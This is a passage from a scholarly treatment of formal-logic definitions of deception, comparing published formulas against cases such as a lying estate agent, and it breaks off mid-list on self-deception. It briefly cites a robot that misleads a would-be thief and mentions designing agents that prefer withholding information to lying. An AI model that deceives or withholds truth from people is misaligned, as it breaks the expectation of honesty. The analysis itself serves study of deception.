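A formula that begins with B_a or I_a is true in each of the three worlds exactly when the part after the operator is true in world 1. The same holds for a formula that begins with C_ab, but with world 2 in place of world 1. Any formula that begins with one of the estate agent's operators therefore has the same truth value in all three worlds, whatever follows the operator. So does any combination of such formulas using "not" and "and". But a definition of deception has to be true in world 1 and false in worlds 2 and 3, so no speaker-side formula can define it.

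In all three cases, the estate agent believes he is in world 1, where his lie works. In worlds 2 and 3 he is wrong, but he could not discover this by introspection.

Comparing the worlds in pairs also shows that a definition must refer to both the customer's actual belief and the actual state of the flat. Worlds 1 and 3 differ in what the customer believes, but the flat is unrenovated in both, so adding ¬p to a speaker-side formula would not distinguish them. Worlds 1 and 2 differ in whether the flat is renovated, but both people have the same beliefs, intentions and communication in each, so a formula that describes only their minds and messages cannot distinguish them either.

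### How far the argument reaches

Because the model has so few worlds, the customer's beliefs in world 1 are strange. They point to world 2, where the estate agent is lying, so she believes both that the flat is renovated and that he is lying to her about it. We can fix this by adding world 4, in which the flat is renovated, he sincerely tells her so and she believes him. All their attitudes in world 4 point back to it. If her beliefs in worlds 1 and 2 point to world 4 instead of world 2, she trusts him, as a deceived customer normally would. His attitudes in the original three worlds have not changed, so the argument still works.

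The model also implies, oddly, that the estate agent intends the flat to be unrenovated, because it is unrenovated in the only world compatible with his intentions. Making world 2 compatible with them as well removes this implication, but the intention operator has other odd consequences that no choice of worlds can remove.

The argument holds whether or not we accept Chisholm and Feehan's negative forms of deception, which leave the victim ignorant. In worlds 2 and 3 the customer has a true belief about whether the flat is renovated, so even on their account the estate agent has not deceived her about it.

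The estate agent may still have deceived the customer about something else. Once the fourth world is added, the customer in world 2 wrongly thinks that the agent believes what he said, just as the guards may be wrong about Ibbieta's opinion. When the deception concerns the speaker's own opinion, the requirement of falsehood is met automatically. If Maximilian believes that there are informants, then the statement that he believes there are none must be false, whether or not there are any. But whether he deceives Alessandro still depends on whether Alessandro believes that statement.

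The argument would fail if BIC had an operator for knowledge. A person can know only what is true, so "the estate agent knows that the customer falsely believes p" is true only if the customer does falsely believe p. That sentence would be false in worlds 2 and 3, even though it begins with an operator for the estate agent. It still would not make a good definition of deception, because someone can deceive without knowing that he has succeeded. Mickey might fool the F.B.I. agents and never find out.

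Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009) used a similar method in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief* to test whether a formula that mentions only an agent's beliefs could be equivalent to "the agent knows p". They built a model with three worlds in which every formula about belief is true in all three worlds, in none, in the first two, or in the third alone. The agent knows p only in the first world, so none of these formulas is equivalent to knowing p. In the estate agent's model, speaker-side formulas cannot distinguish between the worlds at all, since each is true in all three or in none.

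Halpern and colleagues also consider a looser standard, on which we may stipulate a definition as long as the properties we expect follow from it. If knowledge has only fairly weak properties, defining it as true belief meets this standard, even though hardly any philosopher thinks that knowledge is only true belief. Stipulation does not help with deception, because any speaker-side formula we chose as the meaning of "deceive" would still give the wrong result for The Wall or the carpenter, or else miss the customer whom the estate agent deceived.

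### Attempted deception

In all three worlds the estate agent is trying to deceive the customer, and a speaker-side formula can define that attempt. Attempted deception is an act meant to produce a belief that the speaker thinks is false. Lying and half-truth both fit this definition, because their formulas require the speaker to think some statement false and intend the hearer to believe it. In a lie, that statement is the one he makes, and in a half-truth it is the conclusion he wants the hearer to draw.

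The other two categories are less clear. The consultant who bullshits about stocks is not trying to make his client believe anything about them. The salesperson on commission is trying to make the customer believe something he does not think false, so he attempts deception only if we accept Carson's weaker condition, which requires only that the deceiver not believe the statement to be true. The job applicant who keeps quiet about his criminal record attempts deception if he wants the employer to think his record is clean, but not if he merely wants the employer not to think about it.

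The four categories also leave out some attempts to deceive. Pavel's double bluff about Pinsk is not a lie, and it isn't a half-truth because he doesn't want Trofim to believe his statement. We can describe it with a new speaker-side formula, C_ab p ∧ B_a p ∧ I_a B_b ¬p. Speaker-side formulas can therefore express this case, even though the list of categories omits it.

Sakama and colleagues separate deception from their four categories because deception depends on its effect. They count lies, half-truths, intentional bullshit and withholding information as attempts to deceive, and add a causal relation to the logic to define success. *The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) also treats deception as a matter of causation. *A logical account of lying* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2010) had used the word differently, for something they later described as similar to a half-truth.

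## Adding the hearer's belief: the published formulas compared

Logicians have proposed several formulas for deception, most of which add the hearer's belief to the speaker's attitudes. Firozabadi, Tan and Lee gave theirs in *Formal definitions of fraud* (1998), Meggle in *Logik der Täuschung* (2000), Jones and Firozabadi in *On the characterisation of a trusting agent* (2001), O'Neill in *A formal system for understanding lies and deceit* (2003), and Sakama and colleagues in their 2010 paper on lying.

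The table follows Heidenreich's transcriptions, with a for the deceiver and b for the victim. Sakama and colleagues give the same formulas for O'Neill and for Firozabadi, Tan and Lee. The letter m stands for a message or piece of evidence, E_a means "a brings it about that", O means "it ought to be that", and ⇒_s means "counts, in setting s, as".

| Authors | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Firozabadi, Tan and Lee (1998) | ¬B_a p ∧ E_a B_b p | a does not believe p and brings it about that b believes p. |
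| Meggle (2000) | I_a B_b p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ C_ab m ∧ B_a (C_ab m → B_b p) ∧ (C_ab m → B_b p) | a intends b to believe p and believes that p is false. He communicates m, believing that if he does so b will believe p, and he is right about this. |
| Jones and Firozabadi (2001) | ¬B_a p ∧ E_a B_b E_a m ∧ (((E_a m ⇒_s O p) ∧ B_b E_a m) → B_b p) | a does not believe p and makes b believe that a has produced m. If producing m counts in this setting as a sign that p ought to be true, and b believes that a has produced m, then b believes p. |
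| O'Neill (2003) | I_a B_b p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ B_b p | a intends b to believe p and believes that p is false, and b believes p. |
| Sakama and colleagues (2010) | C_ab m ∧ B_a m ∧ I_a B_b m ∧ B_a B_b ((m ∧ ¬B_b ¬p) → p) ∧ B_a ¬B_b ¬p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p | a sincerely communicates m and intends b to believe it. He thinks b will infer p from m unless she already believes ¬p, and thinks she does not believe ¬p. He believes that p is false and intends her to believe it. |

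### Bringing a belief about

Firozabadi, Tan and Lee wanted to check trade procedures for fraud, which they understood as failing to meet an obligation while deceiving someone into thinking that one has met it. For example, an exporter might leave the goods in his warehouse and get the buyer's bank to believe that he has shipped them.

Their operator E_a comes from Pörn's logic of action. E_a B_b p is true only if b believes p and a is the decisive factor in that belief. If a friend has convinced the customer that the flat is renovated, the friend, not the estate agent, brought about her belief.

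They also give a stricter version, with B_a ¬p in place of ¬B_a p. Sakama and colleagues say the weaker version is for agents with no belief either way, but like Carson's condition it covers both the dishonest estate agent and Michael, who had no opinion about the bridge. Two more versions replace E_a with H_a, "attempts to bring about", because Firozabadi, Tan and Lee count someone who tries to deceive and fails as a deceptive agent. Counting failed attempts makes sense for a bank looking for dishonest exporters, but it means these two versions define attempted deception.

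E_a does not imply intention. When Steffi announced a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", she made Paul believe that it was about C. S. Lewis, which she did not believe. Both E_a versions therefore count this as deception. Neither does so when she mistakenly tells him that there is no talk, because she believes that too. This matches Chisholm and Feehan's view of the first example and Carson's view of the second.

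E_a also places no condition on how the belief came about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew makes Ben believe that there are vampires in England by operating on his brain. Linsky, Fuller, Barnes and Mahon, among others, would deny that this is deception, because they think a deceiver must produce evidence on which the victim bases the belief. Andrew does deceive Ben if he writes a book with a supposed proof that vampires exist and it convinces Ben. According to the encyclopedia, he does not deceive Ben by merely getting him to read such a book by someone else. This last verdict is hard to accept, because an estate agent who hands a customer a stranger's survey, knowing that it is wrong, seems to deceive her just as much as one who forges a survey.

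Meggle's formula specifies the message m as the means. Heidenreich explains C_ab m → B_b p as meaning that the message causes the belief. But if the arrow is the ordinary "if … then" of propositional logic, it does not express causation. The formula already contains C_ab m, so the conditional adds only that B_b p is true. Since the estate agent is aware of what he communicates, his believing the conditional adds only that he believes B_b p. The formula would then be true if he wished the customer good morning after a friend had convinced her about the renovation, as long as he knew she was convinced and wanted her to be.

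Meggle's formula, unlike the traditional definition, also requires the deceiver to believe that his message will work. Suppose the estate agent thinks the customer will probably not believe his story about the renovation, but he tells it anyway and she believes it. By the possible-worlds rule, he did not believe that it would work, so on Meggle's formula he has not deceived her.

Jones and Firozabadi were interested in trust, and in settings where an action has an agreed meaning. In Heidenreich's example, getting a plastic card with one's name on it counts as being a student if a university issues the card. Suppose that in the property trade, issuing a renovation certificate counts as a sign that the flat should already have been renovated. The estate agent doesn't believe the flat has been renovated, but he makes the customer believe he has issued a certificate, and she concludes that it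 has.

As Heidenreich prints it, this formula does not require the deception to succeed, although he says it does. The customer's belief that the flat is renovated appears only at the end of a conditional, and one condition is that the convention about certificates exists. If there is no such convention, the conditional is true whatever she believes. Under the formula, the estate agent would then count as deceiving her even if she thought the certificate meant nothing. Adding E_a m ⇒_s O p as a separate requirement would fix this.

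The formula also requires the victim to believe that the deceiver produced the evidence. The case of Alyce's fake rabbit fails this requirement, because Evelyn does not know that Alyce put anything in the garden. More generally, the formula excludes anyone who secretly plants evidence.

Sakama and colleagues report a shorter formula by Firozabadi and Jones that avoids both problems: ¬B_a p ∧ E_a(Δ, B_b p). It means that a does not believe p and makes b believe p by bringing about Δ, the delivery of a document or some information. Sakama and colleagues present it as a definition of lying and object that lying does not have to succeed, but requiring success is an advantage in a definition of deception. The formula also includes the means of deception, Δ, without requiring b to believe anything about who delivered the document.

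### Deceived by someone who did nothing

O'Neill's formula is the shortest that requires both an intention to deceive and a belief held by the victim. It combines the estate agent's intention, his belief that the flat is not renovated, and the customer's belief that it is, but it does not include any action by the agent.

We can see what this omission allows by changing the three-world model so that the estate agent communicates nothing about the renovation. In the original model, his communication pointed only to world 2. In the changed model, it points to both world 1 and world 2 from all three worlds. The flat is unrenovated in one and renovated in the other, so neither C_ab p nor C_ab ¬p is true. Everyone's beliefs and intentions stay the same, and the model still satisfies BIC's restrictions. In any world where the customer believes the flat is renovated, she believes it because a friend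 told her.

| World | Is the flat renovated? | I_a B_b p | B_a ¬p | B_b p | O'Neill's formula | Has the estate agent deceived her about the renovation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | true | true | true | true | No |
| 2 | Yes | true | true | true | true | No |
| 3 | No | true | true | false | false | No |

I_a B_b p and B_a ¬p are still true everywhere, so the formula is true wherever she believes p. In world 1 she is wrong about the flat only because of her friend, and in world 2 she is right.

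Because the model is so small, the estate agent still communicates everything worlds 1 and 2 have in common, including that he believes the flat is unrenovated. We can avoid this by bringing back world 4, where he believes the flat is renovated, and extending his communication relation to include it. This does not change the formula's truth values in the first three worlds.

Sakama and colleagues make the same objection without a model. They write that on O'Neill's definition a can deceive b "regardless of any action of a", which they find rather odd. No choice of model could avoid this, because the formula does not mention a's conduct, so its truth value cannot change when only that conduct changes.

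BIC's rules for intention don't require an act. A defender of O'Neill might still reply that intending something is more than wishing for it. Sakama and colleagues read I_a as "intention in action", so perhaps someone who intends the customer to believe p must already be doing something about it. But even if the estate agent is doing something, it may have no effect, for example if he is only halfway through forging an invoice when the customer's friend telephones.

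Adding C_ab p to O'Neill's formula would exclude the silent estate agent, but it would not solve the coincidence problem, which is that the intention and the belief can both be present without the intention having led to the belief. Consider two customers who hear the same lie about the renovation. One believes it because the estate agent told her, while the other has already heard it from a friend and takes no notice of him. Suppose that neither remembers where she got the idea, so that they have the same beliefs about everything else too. World 1 of the original model, in which the estate agent lies, then describes both cases, because it includes what each customer believes but not why. Since the two cases share a model, every BIC formula has the same truth value in both, however many conditions we add, even though the estate agent deceived only the customer who believed him.

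O'Neill's definitions also do not make every lie a deception, although Heidenreich says O'Neill shows that lying is a subset of deception. O'Neill defines a lie as C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p, and his rules for communication imply that anyone who communicates p intends the hearer to believe that he believes p. Every lie satisfies the first two parts of the deception formula, with B_a p in place of p, because the liar intends b to believe that he believes p and is aware that he doesn't. But the third part, B_b B_a p, is false whenever the hearer sees through the lie, as the carpenter does.

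### An inference that the hearer need not draw

Sakama and colleagues' 2010 formula describes in detail how the deceiver expects the victim to reason. The estate agent truthfully says that the parquet shines (m). He thinks the customer will infer that it is of high quality (p) unless she already believes the opposite. This is a default inference, one that people draw unless they have information against it.

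All seven parts of the formula begin with an operator for the estate agent, so it is a speaker-side formula. The argument from the three-world model shows that no such formula can define deception. If the agent makes the same remark to the carpenter without knowing her trade, all seven parts can be true even though she is not fooled.

BIC also simplifies the default inference. The estate agent believes that the customer does not believe ¬p. Since everyone in BIC takes everyone else to be aware of their own beliefs, he also believes that she believes that she does not believe ¬p. The exception clause in the default inference is that she does not believe ¬p, so he thinks she accepts that the exception does not apply, and therefore that she believes the plain conditional "if m then p". Conversely, anyone who believes the plain conditional also believes the version with the exception clause.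 B_a B_b (m ⊃ p) can therefore replace the default inference without changing when the whole formula is true.

The later formula for half-truth contains this plain conditional. It also drops the requirement that the speaker think the hearer doesn't believe ¬p. Heidenreich reports that Sakama was calling the 2010 formula "half-truth" by 2012, and considers this the better name.

### Heidenreich's five conditions

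In a 2016 review, Heidenreich judges all these formulas by five conditions for deceiving. The deceiver must believe that the statement is false, or at least not believe that it is true. There must be an addressee. The deceiver must intend to deceive, must provide evidence from which the victim draws the conclusion, and must succeed. A formula also must not require a statement or impose any other restriction.

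| Formula | Believed false or not believed | Addressee | Intention | Evidence | Success | Unwanted restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firozabadi, Tan and Lee, with E_a | yes | yes | no | no | yes | none |
| Firozabadi, Tan and Lee, with H_a | yes | yes | no | no | no | none |
| Meggle | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | requires a statement |
| Jones and Firozabadi | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | none |
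| O'Neill | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | none |
| Sakama and colleagues, 2010 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | requires a statement that the speaker believes |
| Sakama and Caminada, eight formulas | yes | yes | optional | no | yes | none |

The table gives Heidenreich's verdicts, and he passes none of the formulas. In his summary, he says those of Meggle, Jones and Firozabadi, and Sakama and Caminada come closest, with one fault each. But he also finds only one fault in O'Neill's formula, the lack of evidence, which is the same fault he finds in Sakama and Caminada's formulas.

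Some of the verdicts depend on how we read the operators. The only fault Heidenreich finds in Meggle's formula is that it requires a statement. If C_ab has the wider meaning that Sakama and colleagues give it, and the arrow means causation, Meggle's formula meets all five conditions and has no unwanted restriction that Heidenreich noticed. It still requires the deceiver to be confident, which ought to count as an unwanted restriction. Jones and Firozabadi's formula does worse than the table suggests, because it doesn't guarantee success and excludes anyone who hides their part in producing the evidence.

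The review is an arXiv preprint rather than a settled standard. Heidenreich says that no definition of lying or deceiving is universally accepted, and he chose the conditions he thought most philosophers supported. His most recent citations are from 2013, so the review does not cover the causal definitions that Sakama and colleagues published in 2014.

More seriously, the five conditions do not require the victim's belief to be false. In The Wall, Ibbieta believes that Gris is not in the cemetery. He addresses the guards, intends them to believe that Gris is there, and gives them his word as evidence. They believe him. All five conditions hold, but Gris is in the cemetery, so Ibbieta has not deceived the guards about where Gris is.

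Heidenreich may have assumed that the belief would be false. He quotes a dictionary that defines deceiving as persuading someone "that something false is the truth", and his evidence condition mentions the listener concluding "the wrong proposition". But he doesn't check whether any of the formulas requires the belief to be false, and elsewhere he describes deception as making the customer believe something that the estate agent does not believe. None of the formulas in the table requires p to be false, so all those that guarantee success have the same problem. A formula could therefore satisfy the whole standard and still misclassify a case on which philosophers agree.

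The addressee condition wrongly excludes some cases of deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that deception has no such condition. Besides the F.B.I. agents who listen in on Mickey and Danny, it mentions the film *Capricorn One*, in which astronauts talking to their wives deceive the NASA handlers who are openly listening. Heidenreich took his conditions for lying from the encyclopedia's 2008 version and kept the addressee condition for deceiving. But the cases he had used to explain that condition, such as an eavesdropper overhearing a falsehood, concern only lying.

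In practice, Heidenreich treats the condition as met whenever a formula has a letter for the person who is to believe p. Every formula has one, so the condition rules nothing out. The letter also doesn't have to stand for an addressee. In O'Neill's formula, b could be the F.B.I., because nobody has to communicate anything to b. Meggle's formula does require a to communicate m to b, so whether it covers the F.B.I. depends on whether communicating with someone includes letting them overhear. Heidenreich is really checking whether the formula mentions a victim, which is a reasonable requirement.

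### What another conjunct can repair

Adding a condition to a formula with "and" can only make the formula true in fewer cases, so it can help when a formula counts too much as deception but not when it counts too little.

Adding a condition repairs several of the faults. Adding ¬p to O'Neill's formula makes it false in world 2, and adding ¬p to any of the others excludes The Wall. Adding B_b p to Sakama and colleagues' 2010 formula excludes the carpenter. Firozabadi, Tan and Lee's formula needs I_a B_b p to exclude Steffi's talk about Lewis, though anyone who accepts inadvertent deception will prefer the formula without that condition.

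Meggle's requirement that the deceiver be confident is the opposite fault. No addition will make his formula true of the estate agent who was surprised to be believed, so we would have to remove B_a (C_ab m → B_b p). We would also have to remove B_a m from the 2010 formula for it to cover a deceiver who misleads someone with evidence he knows to be false. Jones and Firozabadi's formula excludes Alyce because it requires the victim to believe that the deceiver produced the evidence, so we would have to remove or replace that requirement too.

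The coincidence problem also involves counting too much as deception, but BIC has no conjunct that would repair it, because BIC cannot distinguish the customer who believed the estate agent from the one who believed her friend. The repair needs a new operator. The formula of Firozabadi, Tan and Lee already has a suitable one in E_a, and O'Neill's has the intention that theirs lacks. Combining the two and adding ¬p gives:

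¬p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p ∧ E_a B_b p

This formula is true of the dishonest estate agent when the customer trusts him, and of Mickey if the F.B.I. agents believe him. It is false of Ibbieta, of the estate agent the carpenter doesn't believe, and of the one whose customer had already believed her friend. Under this formula, Andrew still counts as deceiving Ben when he operates on Ben's brain, because E_a does not require evidence.

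The combined formula also requires the speaker to intend the belief and to cause it, but not to cause it by acting on that intention. Suppose the estate agent plans to tell the customer on Friday that the flat is renovated. On Thursday he carelessly leaves another flat's renovation invoice on his desk, and she reads it and draws the wrong conclusion. He intends her to have the belief and he has caused it, so the formula is true. But the traditional definition requires him to cause her belief intentionally, and he did not.

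## Requiring falsehood and causation

BIC formulas cannot distinguish the estate agent whose lie worked from the one whose customer had already believed her friend, so Sakama and colleagues add a sign for causation to their logic. The causal conditional p ⇒ q means that q holds as a consequence of p. It is true only if p and q are both true, whereas the ordinary conditional p ⊃ q is true whenever p is false. For an agent who said nothing, the ordinary conditional "If the estate agent lied, the customer believes the flat is renovated" is therefore true, but the causal conditional "The customer believes the flat is renovated as a consequence of his lie" is false because he told no lie.

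### Four definitions of successful deception

Each definition has a whole dishonest act before the arrow and the hearer's belief after it. In the table, LIE, I-BS, WI and HT are the earlier formulas for lying, intentional bullshit, withholding information and half-truth.

| Deception by | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | LIE_ab(p) ⇒ B_b p | The customer believes that the flat is renovated because the estate agent lied to her about it. |
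| Bullshitting | I-BS_ab(p) ⇒ B_b p | A customer believes that a product is good because a salesperson who knows nothing about it praised it. |
| Withholding information | WI_ab(p) ⇒ B_b ¬p | An employer believes that an applicant has no criminal record because he did not mention it. |
| Half-truth | HT_ab(p, q) ⇒ B_b q | Mary expects John to have a stable income because he told her about his permanent job. |

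The applicant intended only that the employer not believe he has a criminal record, and he gets this even if she never thinks about criminal records. Under the formula for withholding information, he has deceived her only if she believes that his record is clean, which is more than he intended. This fits Mahon's view that leaving someone ignorant is not deceiving them.

None of the formulas specifies what the hearer believed beforehand. Sakama and colleagues say that the lie contributes to the customer acquiring the belief in the renovation if she did not yet hold it, and to her keeping it if she did. One formula can therefore cover two of Chisholm and Feehan's eight forms of deception.

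The customer ignores the estate agent's lie because her friend has already convinced her that it is true. She believes exactly what the agent wanted her to believe, but by this definition he has not deceived her.

### How the conditional handles coincidence

Sakama and colleagues give the truth condition only briefly and cite earlier work for the operator's formal properties. Starting from the actual world, the model selects certain worlds in which p is true, and q must be true in all of them.

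The selection has to include more than the actual world. Otherwise LIE_ab(p) ⇒ B_b p would be true whenever the estate agent lies and the customer believes p, and the coincidence problem would return. Suppose it also includes a world in which he tells the same lie but the friend never telephones. The customer who trusted him still believes p in that world, so the conditional can be true of her, but the customer who ignored him has no opinion about the renovation there, so the conditional is false of her.

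A third customer is a harder case. Her friend convinced her on Monday and the estate agent lied to her on Tuesday, but she is trusting and would have believed him if her friend had never telephoned. If she believes in the renovation in every selected world, the conditional is true, although his lie made no difference. We could also require that she would not have believed it if he had not lied, but that test fails if the estate agent convinces her on Monday and her friend was going to tell her the same thing on Tuesday. He has deceived her, even though she would have believed it by Tuesday anyway.

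These are familiar problems for any theory of causation. Someone defining deception can give ⇒ its ordinary causal meaning and use the best available account of causes. *Defining deception in structural causal games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) bases its definition on games that come with a causal model. The conditional also doesn't specify how the lie must produce the belief, which matters for whether the speaker deceived intentionally.

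### The missing condition of falsehood

The definition of deception by lying gives the wrong result for The Wall. Ibbieta lies to the guards about where Gris is, and they believe him because he said so, which makes LIE_ab(p) ⇒ B_b p true. The definition therefore counts them as deceived, even though their belief is correct.

Sakama and colleagues first describe deception as causing someone to have a false belief, yet none of their four formulas requires the belief to be false. They also say that deception succeeds if a dishonest act makes the hearer's beliefs match what the speaker intended. Ibbieta's lie made the guards believe what he intended, but the belief was true.

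The repair, which only lies about the speaker's own opinion can do without, is to add ¬p:

¬p ∧ (LIE_ab(p) ⇒ B_b p)

The new condition, ¬p, belongs outside the causal conditional. LIE_ab(p) ⇒ (B_b p ∧ ¬p) would mean that the lie causes p to be false, as well as causing b to believe p. The estate agent's lie that the flat had been renovated did not cause the flat to be unrenovated.

The other three definitions have the same gap. Michael, who has no opinion about the bridge, might assure Gertrude that it is safe when it is in fact safe. A job applicant might keep quiet about a conviction that, unknown to him, a court has removed from his record. John might tell Mary about his permanent job just after a buyer has rescued his company. The hearers end up with true beliefs, but the formulas count them as deceived. The hearer's resulting belief has to be false, so the formula for bullshit also needs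 ¬p, the one for withholding needs p, and the one for half-truth needs ¬q.

In *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes*, Fowler, Thieme and Licato's definition of deception in words requires the resulting belief to be false, but their rule for inferring deception does not. In their example, a robot guarding a laboratory has the key. To get rid of a would-be thief, it tells him that it has given the key to the building's secretary. Under the rule, the robot has deceived the thief if it carried out its deceptive action and he did what it wanted. The rule would still apply if the robot had dropped the key without noticing and the secretary had picked it up.

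A definition can also require falsehood by requiring knowledge. Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and BS*, defines a lie as a statement that the speaker knows is not true. Since people can know only what is true, the statement must be false, so Ibbieta does not lie. We could define deception in the same way and leave out ¬p, but in Caminada's logic, S5, anyone who does not know something knows that he does not know it. Ibbieta cannot know that Gris is somewhere other than the cemetery, because Gris is in the cemetery. S5 then implausibly implies that Ibbieta knows he does not know this, however convinced he is. Adding ¬p as a separate condition avoids this implication.

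A definition of deception should require p to be false while the hearer believes it. *Beyond the Spell* (Icard and Fervari, 2024) mentions lies that are false at first but become true once someone announces them. Suppose the estate agent tells a room of buyers, none of whom has an opinion yet, that everyone in the room believes the flat is renovated. Each buyer assumes that the others must know something and comes to believe in the renovation too. The agent's statement was false when he made it, but it is true by the time the buyers believe it. He has deceived them about the flat, but not about what everyone in the room now believes. BIC cannot specify when p must be false because it has no operator for time.

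### What the speaker can tell

Even without ¬p, a liar can be wrong about whether he has deceived someone. But suppose the customer truthfully tells the estate agent that she believes the flat is renovated and that she believes it because of him. Under the published formula, he is then right to conclude that he has deceived her. If we add ¬p, he could still be wrong, and he would have to find out whether the flat is actually renovated, because learning more about her mind wouldn't settle it.

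Anyone who lies that p already believes ¬p, so he believes the repaired formula, which adds ¬p, exactly when he believes the published one. This may be why the condition is easy to leave out. It also means that the only mistake a liar can make about the condition is Ibbieta's, which is to think he has deceived someone when what he said was true.

If Michael is instead bullshitting, he may be certain that he caused Gertrude to believe the bridge is safe. But he has no opinion about whether it is safe, so under the repaired formula he also has no opinion about whether he has deceived her.

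### Eight formulas for Chisholm and Feehan's forms

The four causal definitions sort deception by the speaker's attitude and by whether he says anything. Sakama and Caminada had earlier written a longer list, based on Chisholm and Feehan's eight forms. The table follows Heidenreich's transcription, which adds a second operator, F_a, alongside E_a. F_a means "a lets it continue to be the case that".

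| Effect on the hearer | By communicating p | By not communicating ¬p |
|---|---|---|
| She acquires a false belief | B_a ¬p ∧ C_ab p → E_a B_b p | B_a ¬p ∧ ¬C_ab ¬p → E_a B_b p |
| She keeps a false belief | B_a ¬p ∧ C_ab p → F_a B_b p | B_a ¬p ∧ ¬C_ab ¬p → F_a B_b p |
| She loses a true belief | B_a ¬p ∧ C_ab p → E_a ¬B_b ¬p | B_a ¬p ∧ ¬C_ab ¬p → E_a ¬B_b ¬p |
| She fails to gain a true belief | B_a ¬p ∧ C_ab p → F_a ¬B_b ¬p | B_a ¬p ∧ ¬C_ab ¬p → F_a ¬B_b ¬p |

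If the arrow were the ordinary conditional, all eight formulas would be true of the sincere estate agent, because he does not believe ¬p and so the part before the arrow is false. The arrow should therefore be causal, and Sakama and colleagues cite this earlier paper for the properties of ⇒. Sakama and Caminada call reasoning about deception "nonmonotonic", meaning that learning more can make us withdraw a conclusion. For example, we may expect the estate agent's lie to convince the customer until we learn that she has the surveyor's report open in front of her.

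Despite their labels, the eight formulas do not require any of the hearer's beliefs to be false or the lost beliefs to be true. Since p is the falsehood in every case, adding ¬p to each formula would fix this.

Each formula also has a version with the intention I_a B_b p, but this intention fits the bottom two rows badly. Suppose the estate agent wants the customer to believe that the flat is dry, but he only manages to talk her out of believing that it is damp. She now has no opinion, so his intention has failed, but the case still satisfies the formula for intended deception.

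Requiring the intention is more useful in the right-hand column. Suppose a plumber who once worked in the flat knows that nobody has renovated it, and he has not told the customer either. If silence can cause a belief, his silence may have contributed to hers as much as the estate agent's did. The logic cannot express that only the estate agent had a duty to tell her, but requiring the intention at least excludes the plumber, who has never heard of her.

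### Sakama's later definitions

In 2015 Sakama defined deception in a dynamic epistemic logic, which has operators for announcements that change what people believe. Fowler and colleagues quote one of its axioms for a credulous hearer, who assumes that the speaker is sincere. Here [¡_a p] means "after a lies that p", and [!_a p] means "after a truthfully announces p":

[¡_a p] B_b q ≡ (B_a ¬p ⊃ B_b [!_a p] q)

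Under the axiom, the hearer responds to a lie as though it were sincere. If the estate agent believes that the flat is not renovated but says that it is, the customer then believes whatever she thinks would be true after a truthful announcement that it is renovated. But a sceptical hearer accepts only what is consistent with her existing beliefs, so the carpenter rejects the agent's claim about the parquet.

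Unlike BIC, this logic can describe the customer before and after the lie in one model. But "after he lies, she believes p" is also true of a customer whose friend had already convinced her, if the lie does not change her mind. We could require that she not believe p beforehand, but this would exclude anyone who would have given up a false belief without the lie.

Sakama later returned to causation, using a logic that records when beliefs are held. He distinguished deception by lying, bluffing, truthful telling and omission, depending on whether the speaker says anything and, if so, whether the speaker believes it. He treated intentional deception as a further case, so someone who accepts Chisholm and Feehan's wider use of "deceive" can use the basic types without requiring intention.

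### Whether a list can serve as a definition

We could join the definitions with "or" into one formula, but it could still omit some cases of deception. Pavel's successful double bluff about Pinsk is neither a lie nor a half-truth, and it fits none of the four causal definitions, because he believes what he says and has not withheld his destination.

Sakama and Caminada's eight formulas also omit Pavel's case. Let p be the false statement that Pavel is not going to Pinsk. The left-hand formulas require him to communicate p, and the right-hand ones require him not to communicate ¬p. Pavel communicates ¬p, so he meets neither requirement.

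The categories also overlap. When the estate agent lies that the flat is renovated, he also withholds the information that it is not, because he believes it is not, does not say so, and intends the customer not to believe it. Sakama and colleagues prove that every lie that p is a case of withholding ¬p. It does not follow that every deception by lying is also a deception by withholding, because the agent's silence alone might not have convinced the customer. Icard and Fervari divide misdirection into hiding the truth and presenting something false, but a magician can do both at once, as in the French Drop, where she hides a coin in her left hand while pretending to pass it to her right.

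Overlap is harmless in a disjunction, since a case only has to satisfy one of the formulas. The omissions matter more. We could add a formula for the double bluff, but only because we had already recognised it as deception, since the list itself gives no reason to include it.

The members of the list do have something in common. Fowler and colleagues prefer a definition they take from Mahon, on which one person deceives another by causing them to believe something that is false and that the deceiver does not believe. Adding ¬p to the first formula of Firozabadi, Tan and Lee expresses this:

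¬p ∧ ¬B_a p ∧ E_a B_b p

This formula covers the double bluff and, if E_a includes bringing something about by silence, the four repaired causal definitions. It does not cover the negative forms, in which the hearer ends up without a belief. Anyone who thinks deceiving must be intentional can add I_a B_b p. The separate definitions are still useful for designing agents that prefer withholding information to lying, but a single formula better explains why the behaviors they define all count as deception.

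### False information from an honest intermediary

Suppose the owner of a flat misleads an estate agent into believing that it has been renovated, and the agent sincerely tells a customer that it has. The owner has deceived the agent, but it is less clear who, if anyone, has deceived the customer.

The estate agent did not lie to her, since he believed what he told her. The owner believed it was false, but he never spoke to her, so if communication means direct communication, C_ac p is false and so is the formula for lying to her. The owner also withheld the truth from her, but his silence would have had no effect without the estate agent's statement. A definition that covers only two people at a time therefore leaves out the owner's part in her mistake.

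Sakama treats this as a separate type, indirect deception, in which false information passes from one person to another. We can express an intentional version by extending the repaired definition of deception by lying:

¬p ∧ I_a B_c p ∧ (LIE_ab(p) ⇒ B_c p)

The owner lies to the estate agent, intends the customer to believe the lie, and causes her to believe it. If he had only wanted to impress the agent and had never thought about buyers, he would not have intended the customer to believe the lie, so I_a B_c p would be false. On Carson's view, he would have deceived the agent but misled the customer inadvertently, whereas Chisholm and Feehan could say that he deceived them both.

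The intermediary is also a problem for the shorter formula with E_a. If the decisive factor in the customer's belief must be the person who told her, the formula misses the owner. If it can be someone further back in the chain, the formula includes him, but we need to decide how far back to go. Fowler and colleagues say that Mahon's definition excludes deception caused by a third party. Here, though, the owner and the estate agent both contributed to the customer's belief, and only the owner was dishonest.

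Indirect deception is still speaker-relative, but it depends on the beliefs and intentions of someone other than the person who spoke to the victim. The estate agent's beliefs and intentions would not reveal any deception.

### Deceiving oneself

BIC allows communication with oneself, such as keeping a diary, so we can put a in place of b in the definitions. Deception by lying then becomes LIE_aa(p) ⇒ B_a p, which can never be true:

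1. A causal conditional implies that both of its parts are true, so the agent lies to himself that p and also believes p.
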